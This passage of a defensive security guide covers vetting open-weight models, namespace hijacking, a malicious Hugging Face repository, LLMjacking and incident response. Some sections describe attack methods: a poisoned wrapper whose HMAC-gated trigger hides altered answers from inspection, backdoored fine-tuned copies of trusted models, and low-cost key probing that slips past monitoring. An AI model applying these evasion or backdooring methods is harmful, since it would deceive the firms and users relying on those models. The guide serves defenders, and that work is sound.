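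ModelShield loads and runs a model while recording the requests the model makes to the operating system. Half its scans finished within 12.3 seconds. It caught all 29 published evasion methods that Ali and Case tried. Like any tool of this kind, though, it cannot detect a payload that does nothing during the test.

### The intake procedure

The firm should carry out the first five steps on a disposable machine that holds no secrets and cannot reach the rest of its network.

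1. Find the model through a link on the publisher's own website and record the full hash of the commit. Download that exact revision without loading it.
2. List the files. Keep the safetensors weights and the configuration, and delete any pickle copies and unneeded scripts.
3. If the model comes only as pickle, refuse it or convert it. Disconnect the machine from the internet and use PyTorch's restricted loader for the conversion, because converting a pickle file means loading it.
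4. Scan the original files with at least two tools, and investigate any warning or failed scan.
5. With the internet still disconnected, load the model and send it test requests. Record any programs it starts, any connections it attempts and any files it opens outside its own folder.
6. Hash and sign the whole folder, including the tokenizer and the chat template, and copy it to an internal registry.
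7. Allow the serving engine to load models only from that registry.

This Python code downloads one revision and leaves out pickle files and scripts:

```python
from huggingface_hub import snapshot_download

snapshot_download(
    "<publisher>/<model>",
    revision="<full commit hash>",
    allow_patterns=["*.safetensors", "*.json"],
    local_dir="candidate",
)
```

Some models keep their tokenizer or chat template in a file with another extension, which the developer can add by name.

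Hugging Face has released a tool that converts PyTorch models to safetensors, according to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025). After converting a model, the firm should check that both versions produce the same outputs for a few test prompts.

The records from the fifth step can be hard to interpret, because loading a harmless model also produces thousands of requests to the operating system. Ali and Case cite an earlier tool that looked for suspicious requests, and 84% of the models it flagged were harmless. It helps to load a trusted model of the same design first and look only at how the two sets of records differ.

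The internal registry needs protection too. VPN Central's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack* describes a flaw in two versions of the Python library for Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models. The library used predictable names for storage buckets and did not check who owned them, so an outsider could replace a model during upload. Google released the permanent fix in version 1.148.0 in April 2026. The firm should choose its own bucket and confirm ownership.

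To serve the approved copy, the engine can start like this:

```bash
HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1 vllm serve /models/<model>/<commit hash> \
  --load-format safetensors \
  --chat-template /templates/<reviewed template>
```

The first setting stops the Hugging Face software from contacting the hub, and `--load-format` prevents a fallback to pickle. A network rule should also block the hub, in case somebody removes the first setting.

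The firm can test the intake by submitting a harmless pickle file, a repository with an extra script, and a copy of an approved model with one changed line in its chat template. It should also try to start the engine with a model's Hugging Face name instead of a path in the registry. All four attempts should fail.

### Abandoned account names

Hugging Face identifies a model by its owner's account name followed by the model's name, as in `ExampleLab/translator`. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) reported that when an owner deletes an account, anyone can register the account name again. A stranger can then upload a different model as `ExampleLab/translator`, and software that still refers to that name will download the new model.

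When a model's owner deletes their account, the model is unavailable until somebody registers the account name again, so users may notice a problem. If the owner moved the model to another account first, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new location and they keep working. Once a stranger registers the old name and uploads a model there, the redirect stops and users get the stranger's model.

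Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found that Google's Vertex AI catalogue still offered models whose owners had deleted their accounts, and marked them as verified. The researchers registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container running it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim.

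Saraf and Balassiano removed their test models and reported no criminal use of the method. They told Google about it in February 2025, and Google now checks daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment. In September, they said the wider problem remained.

Pinning a commit hash protects the firm, because the stranger's repository will not contain that commit and the download will fail. The failure could still interrupt the service if the engine downloads its model at startup. Keeping an internal copy of the model also avoids that interruption.

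### The malicious repository with 244,000 reported downloads

On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. The repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), it reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

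HiddenLayer first called the number of downloads, 244,000, "likely artificially inflated", and its updated report says the figures were "almost certainly" inflated. The evidence it published concerns the likes. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. HiddenLayer did not estimate how many people downloaded the files or ran the malware, so 244,000 is not a count of victims.

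The instructions told users to run a script, `loader.py` or `start.bat`, so the attack did not depend on a malicious model file. The Python script printed fake training output, then fetched a command from a public website and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, this eventually installed a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other files. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without an error message.

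Safetensors and a pickle scanner would not have protected someone who followed these instructions. This version would not have affected the example firm's Linux servers, but a data scientist trying the model on a Windows laptop would have been exposed. The firm should therefore ban running a new model's scripts on laptops, even if the model's instructions call for it.

A test on an isolated machine might also have missed the malware, because the final program checked for a virtual machine or a debugger. Without an internet connection, the script could not have fetched its command, but the records from the fifth step would still have shown the attempt to connect. This is a good reason to treat any attempted connection as a failed test.

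HiddenLayer found six more repositories with nearly the same script under another account. They were named after popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and the owner had uploaded them all on 24 April, almost two weeks before the discovery. Attackers can inflate a repository's likes and its place on the trending list, so both are poor guides to its safety.

### Poisoned deployment templates

A publisher can also change what users see without modifying the weights. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested this in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* with two kinds of file that often accompany a model: a wrapper, which is code that builds the prompt and formats the answer, and metadata, which is a settings file that the wrapper reads.

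In their design, the attacker republishes a genuine model with an altered wrapper and altered metadata. The wrapper contains a harmless-looking piece of text called the marker. The metadata contains two values, a and h, which the wrapper checks each time it runs:

- HMAC(k, marker) = a, where HMAC is a hash that nobody can compute without the secret key k
- SHA-256(N(W)) = h, where W is the text of the wrapper and N removes comments and extra spaces

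The wrapper changes the model's answer only if both checks succeed. Someone who inspects the metadata sees two meaningless values, and the wrapper on its own does nothing unusual. If anyone edits the wrapper's code, the second check fails and the answers return to normal, which makes the altered answers harder to investigate.

The researchers tried this on 15 language and image models with harmless changes, such as a banner added to the answer. The checks worked every time, and accuracy on standard tests hardly changed. On one test of whether a text is positive or negative, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.8%, so a firm that measured only accuracy would probably not notice.

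They then tested four defences on five of the models. Without any defence, the change was visible in 91% to 100% of answers.

| Defence | Answers in which the change was still visible |
|---|---|
| Inspecting the metadata | 73% to 80% |
| Scanning the wrapper | 71% to 78% |
| PromptShield, a filter for suspicious text | 68% to 76% |
| Signing the model but not the wrapper or metadata | 75% to 82% |

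These figures are weak evidence of how the defences compare. Signing only the model should have had no effect, because the signature did not cover the altered files, yet the share still fell. Arif and colleagues attribute values below 100% partly to how their tests displayed and read the answers.

The attack is also less practical than the results may suggest. The secret key must be on the victim's machine when the wrapper runs, for example in an environment variable, so an outsider would need a way to put it there. If a firm runs a stranger's wrapper as ordinary Python, the stranger could do much more harm than adding a banner, without needing a key.

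According to the researchers, a signature that covers the whole bundle, including the wrapper and metadata, blocks the attack. The firm must trust the signer. The example firm can avoid the problem by writing its own wrapper and reviewing changes to it like any other code. If it adopts someone else's wrapper, the intake should cover every file in the bundle.

### Backdoors in the weights

None of these checks shows whether the weights contain a backdoor added during training. A safetensors file can hold poisoned weights, and scanners look for code, which this kind of backdoor does not need. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list backdoors among the risks of training, which happens before packaging. Running the model in isolation would reveal the backdoor only if a test request happened to contain the trigger.

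The risk is probably higher for modified copies than for a well-known developer's own release. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) warns that an attacker can take a trusted model, train harmful behaviour into it and publish the result as a fine-tuned or quantized (compressed to use less memory) version. Users expect such versions to behave slightly differently, so they may not find a change suspicious.

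The firm can reduce this risk by downloading the original release and doing any fine-tuning or compression itself. It still has to trust the original developer, so it should limit what the model's output can do, for example by requiring a customer's approval before the assistant changes or shares a file.

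## Detecting a compromise and responding to it

Some attackers will get past these controls, so the example firm also has to notice a theft and limit what the thief gains from it. It may have little time to do so. Unit 42, the incident response team of Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which thieves began using exposed AI credentials within minutes. The charges reached nearly $1 million before the victims stopped them.

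### From a stolen key to a resold subscription

Sysdig coined the name LLMjacking for this kind of theft in 2024. That May, *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to run a victim's hosted models, which could cost the victim $46,000 a day. By September, attackers were switching on models the victim had never enabled, and the possible cost had passed $100,000 a day, according to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*.

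Thieves still find many keys in public code, but they also trick people into giving up their access. David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, describes a group that ran a fake sign-up page for AI users and persuaded visitors to paste in a token from the real service. The token let the group in without a password or a second login factor.

Thieves then test what they have. The security account O RLY CYBER (2026) summarises research by Datadog on how they do this with AWS keys:

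1. They ask AWS which account the key belongs to, which shows that it works.
2. They list the models available on Amazon Bedrock in several regions.
3. They send a tiny prompt, such as "ping", and cap the answer at four tokens.
4. Some tools also check how much credit the account has.

Some of these tools look specifically for Anthropic's Claude models. They usually send the prompt through Bedrock's Converse operation, which accepts the same request format for every model, so a firm that monitors only `InvokeModel` calls would miss it. These tests cost almost nothing, and David reports that one victim's detection tools did not notice a group's single-token requests.

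Some attackers don't need a stolen key. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* documents a campaign against model servers left open to the internet. *Active Campaign Detected* counts 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days and reports that the attackers tried placeholder keys such as `dev-token`, listed the models and judged the quality of the answers. A marketplace called silver.inc then sold discounted access to more than 30 providers.

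The thief and the seller are often different people. Sellers provide access through proxies, which Google calls "LLM Mixers" and Unit 42 calls transfer stations. These proxies pool many keys behind one address, much like the example firm's own gateway, and many run on the open-source programs new-api and one-api. Buyers include developers who want cheap access and people in countries where the provider does not sell. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* found discounts of 70% to 90%. Truesec mentions one resale operation that spanned almost 33,000 IP addresses, so blocking individual addresses is unlikely to help much.

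### What victims have paid, and who has tried to stop it

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on incidents that its Mandiant investigators handled this year. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes the Google report's figures for bills at some organisations, which were more than $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million in total. These are the largest bills investigators saw, so they do not indicate a typical loss.

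In one case, attackers made more than 500,000 model requests in under eight hours, or about 17 a second. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) adds that one resale service left a victim with almost $1 million in costs while charging its own customers about $60 a month. The service would have needed about 16,700 monthly subscriptions to earn that much.

Unit 42 warns that victims have little chance of getting the money back. Some providers respond to the abuse by logging hijacked users out and removing their stored payment cards, according to Okta's *signing in without actually signing in*.

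In the best-known court case, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a US federal court in Virginia in December 2024 for stealing customers' keys to its Azure OpenAI service and selling access with tools that bypassed the safety filters. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group used, and in February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The case disrupted one group, but the 2026 reports suggest that the trade as a whole has grown, and a firm whose keys are stolen shouldn't count on legal action or a refund.

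### Signals and their blind spots

The table lists eight signals. CloudTrail is AWS's log of requests to its services, and GitHub's audit log records changes that members make to an organisation.

| Signal | Where to find it, and the logging it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model requests in a cloud region, or from a country, that the firm does not use | CloudTrail, recording every region | Thieves who copy the firm's usual pattern |
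| Attempts to list models | CloudTrail, including successful requests | Thieves who guess a model's name |
| A new long-lived key or service account | CloudTrail, or another cloud's equivalent | Thieves who use only the keys they stole |
| Spending above budget | Gateway's spending log and each provider's console | Cheap tests, and hours of use before the bill updates |
| Traffic to a new outside host | Outbound proxy and DNS logs, by program | Data sent to a host the firm allows |
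| Changed branch rules | GitHub audit log, copied to separate storage | Attacks that leave the rules alone, such as a poisoned cache |
| Deleted pipeline runs | GitHub audit log, plus copies of the run logs | Attackers who leave the records in place |
| Use of a decoy key | The decoy service's alert | Thieves who never try that key |

The firm should examine successful requests as carefully as blocked ones. Datadog's *Amazon Bedrock discovery attempt by long term access key* describes a ready-made rule that looks for attempts AWS denied, so a thief whose stolen key has the right permissions would not trigger it. eSecurity Planet's *AntiFox-Linked AWS Attacks Access Secrets Despite Blocked API Calls* (2026) reports attacks in which intruders reached production secrets even though AWS had refused some of their requests. After a burst of refusals, the firm should check everything else the same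 identity did.

The type of identity making a model request can be a clue to a compromise. According to Wiz's *A new type of long-lived key on AWS*, long-term Bedrock keys belong to users and short-term ones to roles. If the firm's programs use only roles, any model request from a user is suspicious. Datadog's *Creation of new AWS Bedrock long term access key with no expiration* covers a related sign, the creation of a key that never expires.

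CloudTrail records that someone called a model, but not the prompt they sent. To record prompts, the firm has to turn on Bedrock's invocation logging, which is off by default. This log will contain customers' prompts, so it needs protection too. Unit 42 warns that attackers with a developer's account can switch off logging and usage alerts, so the firm should send its logs to an account that its engineers can't change and set up an alert in case the logs stop arriving.

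Cloud billing data often lags by several hours. If a thief were spending $100,000 a day, a 12-hour delay would allow $50,000 of spending before any alert. The gateway's log is available sooner, and comparing it with the provider's count exposes requests that bypassed the gateway. If the provider counts 41 million tokens for a day, the gateway logged 32 million and the pipeline's test jobs used one million, somebody else probably used the other eight million. The two counts never match exactly, so the firm needs a week or two of normal figures before it can set a sensible alert threshold.

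New outbound hosts need an automatic alert, because a person reading a list of them may miss a bad one. In both attacks on LiteLLM, the malware sent its data to a domain with "litellm" in its name, which looks fairly normal in a gateway's traffic.

In October, the deletion of pipeline runs might have given LiteLLM 11 days' warning, and the changes to branch protection about an hour and a half. Both events are rare in ordinary work, so alerts on them would produce few false alarms. The alerts should go to someone who is awake, and they must not depend on an account the attacker may control.

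### Decoy keys

A decoy key is a credential that grants no access and that no legitimate program uses. GitGuardian's *lessons on secrets security from datadog research* explains that any attempt to use one raises an alarm, even a check of whether it works. Decoys are therefore good at catching the quiet checks that budget alerts miss. Thieves tried hrbrmstr's planted AWS keys within ten seconds.

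The firm could put decoys in the gateway's environment, in a Kubernetes Secret, on each runner and in a `.env` file on each developer's laptop. Each place should have a different decoy, so that the alarm identifies the machine that leaked. Malware that copies every environment variable will take the decoy along with the real keys.

Secrets can leak without triggering a decoy, because the thief may try the real key first or sell the stolen secrets without testing them. Some thieves can also recognise decoys. An AWS key's identifier reveals which account issued it, and the scanner TruffleHog uses this to spot keys from well-known decoy services without setting off an alert. Decoys are harder to spot if the firm issues them from its own ordinary-looking account.

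The firm's own secret scanner will also trigger the decoy keys if it tests the keys it finds. Staff should exclude the decoys from the scanner, then use each one once from outside the network to check that the alert reaches a person.

### Spending caps and automatic key disabling

Unit 42 notes that many providers set no limit on use, to avoid interrupting customers' work. A spending cap limits the loss from a theft. If a firm normally spends $400 a day with a provider and sets a hard cap of $1,000 a day, a thief can run up about $600 in charges on an ordinary day.

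The cap can also cause an outage. A thief spending $100,000 a day would use up that $600 in about nine minutes, and the provider would then refuse the firm's own requests too. A faulty retry loop could have the same effect. To limit the damage, the firm can give production, testing and each team their own provider projects with separate caps, and let the gateway switch to the other provider.

Someone with an administrator's account can also raise or remove caps. David reports that several of Mandiant's victims had never used the AI service that the thieves switched on, so they would have had little reason to cap it. The example firm should block model services in every cloud account that doesn't need them. Sugue describes an attacker who watched the victim's billing page while repeatedly creating and deleting service accounts. Changing accounts this way would get around a limit on any single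 account, but a limit on the whole organisation would still work.

Some providers also disable keys that turn up in public. GitHub tells participating providers when it finds one of their keys in a public repository, and Anthropic and OpenAI can then disable the key. AWS instead leaves the key active but attaches a policy that blocks certain risky actions, so the owner still has to revoke the key. AWS added Bedrock to the blocked actions in October 2024.

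Automatically disabling keys found in public code can cut off a key before a thief scanning that code uses it. It doesn't help when malware steals a key, because that key may never appear in public. It can also take down production without warning if somebody commits the wrong key. That outage is usually better than leaving the key active, since the firm would have had to revoke it anyway. Developers should have their own keys, so that an ordinary mistake doesn't affect customers, and the firm should practise by disabling a key in its test environment.

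### A worked response: two hours of malware on the gateway

Suppose the example firm's gateway starts running a malicious LiteLLM release at noon. At 14:00, after the malware has been running for two hours, an engineer reads a warning and finds the release in the gateway's bill of materials. The table gives a target time for each step, assuming that two or three people are available. These times are suggestions, not measurements from real incidents.

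| Hours after discovery | Step | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | Isolate the gateway and pause automatic builds | No traffic enters or leaves it |
| 0 to 0.5 | From a clean laptop, disable both provider keys and end the gateway's cloud sessions | The provider and the cloud reject the old credentials |
| 0.25 to 1 | Preserve evidence | Memory, disk and logs are in separate storage |
| 0.5 to 2 | Find and remove persistence | Nobody can find an unexplained account, program or startup file |
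| 1 to 2 | List every secret the gateway could reach | Each secret has a person responsible for it |
| 2 to 3 | Revoke the rest, starting with those that open the most | Every old value fails a test |
| 3 to 4 | Issue new secrets from a clean machine and rebuild the gateway | A clean gateway answers customers |
| 4 to 12 | Search for use of the stolen secrets | Every use since noon has an explanation |
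| By 24 | Notify customers and suppliers | Each has a named contact and a list of what to change |
| By 72 | Notify regulators, where the law requires it | The firm has a record of the notice |

Isolation comes first because malware on the gateway could read any replacement key. The firm should cut the pod off from the network but leave it running, since deleting it destroys its memory and any files the malware wrote. In Kubernetes, network rules that allow traffic are cumulative, so a new rule that blocks everything doesn't stop a connection that an older rule allows. The engineer also has to delete the older rules for the gateway's namespace. Some network plugins leave existing connections open, so someone must check that they have closed.

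The provider keys need to be disabled before the full list is ready. Disabling them causes no extra downtime, because the isolated gateway can't use them. Every hour of delay could cost about $4,200 at the worst rate Google reported. Thirty minutes after discovery is two and a half hours after the infection, which is sooner than the October attacker tested stolen AWS keys but too late to stop the fastest thieves Unit 42 has seen.

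Preserving evidence delays the cleanup slightly, but the firm needs the evidence to learn what the malware did. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) note in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that the October malware could load more code from a remote server, so it may have looked for more than a published list shows. If nobody on the team can copy the machine's memory, they should take a snapshot of its disk and leave the machine isolated for a specialist.

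The infected container never goes back into service, so staff should search for persistence mostly in other places. Because the March malware spread through Kubernetes clusters, they should look for new pods and service accounts in the cluster, new users and keys in the cloud account, and new SSH keys on the machines. They should also check the gateway's database for new administrators, virtual keys, guardrails and routes, because the rebuilt gateway will read the same tables. Anything they find may add secrets to the list.

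To make that list, the team starts with the firm's inventory and adds whatever was in the pod's files, environment and database. The next table orders the gateway's secrets by reach, starting with credentials that can open other systems or create more credentials.

| Order | Secret | What a thief could do with it | How to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cloud role and service account | Reach other systems, depending on permissions | Deny all sessions issued before now, and delete the service account |
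| 2 | Two provider keys | Run expensive models from anywhere | Disable them at once, then delete them |
| 3 | Database password | Read logs, prompts and stored keys | Change it and close every open connection |
| 4 | Master key and salt key | Create virtual keys; decrypt a copied database | Replace both before the new gateway starts |
| 5 | Serving engine's key and virtual keys | Use models within set limits | Replace them and hand out new ones |

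Kubernetes cancels a pod's service account token when someone deletes the pod, so keeping the pod as evidence leaves the stolen token valid until it expires. Deleting the service account cancels the token immediately. The salt key is simpler to change during the response than in a planned rotation, because the firm needs new provider keys anyway and can enter them under the new salt key.

The customers' OAuth tokens are in the assistant's database. If the gateway had access only to its own tables, the malware could not have read the tokens there. If the gateway's password gave access to the whole database server, the tokens belong near the top of the list, and the firm must cancel each one at the customer's cloud drive provider and delete its own copy.

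The firm removes the malicious version from its private mirror and build caches, because the next daily build could otherwise bring the malware back. It then rebuilds from the last approved image digest. It enters the new secrets into the secrets manager from a laptop that never had the package installed.

The search for misuse must cover activity from noon, when the malware first ran, not just from 14:00. Staff should search the provider's usage records, the cloud logs and the database logs for requests made with each stolen key from unfamiliar addresses. They should also check whether any stolen credential was used to create another. Finding no misuse is reassuring only if the relevant log was on at the time, so the incident record should note which logs were missing.

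The firm should warn its business customers early, even if it can't yet say whether anybody read their prompts, because customers may have pasted their own passwords or keys into them. Under European data protection law, a company that handles personal data for another company must tell that other company about a breach without undue delay. The company responsible for the data then generally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify the regulator. The firm should also tell both model providers, since they may have records it can't see and reporting quickly may help with a disputed bill.

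### Common mistakes

Staff sometimes replace keys while logged in to the infected machine. Many cloud command-line tools are Python programs and would have started the October malware, so running the command that creates a new key could expose that key to the thief. Logging in there with an administrator's account is worse, because the malware may steal that session too.

Another mistake is to change passwords without revoking sessions and OAuth tokens. OAuth tokens like those stolen from LiteLLM often still work after a password change, so the owner has to revoke each one or remove the application's access. Staff should also end browser sessions, since infostealer malware commonly copies login cookies.

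Installing a clean version over the malicious one leaves a laptop or server infected, and with the October release it would have restarted the malware. Staff must delete the startup files before installing the clean version. Wiping the machine is safer still, because the backdoor may have installed something that no published list includes.

Stopping at the first stolen key may be the most damaging mistake. A surprising model bill tends to draw attention to the key that caused it, but the thief probably found that key next to others. David notes that intruders looked for further secrets in victims' source code, log files and databases, and also set up new accounts and keys for themselves. Sysdig warns that people who buy resold access may have further plans for the victim's systems. Grafana lost its repositories through a single credential that it had missed. The firm should keep the incident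 open until it knows how the first key got out and has revoked every credential stored with it.
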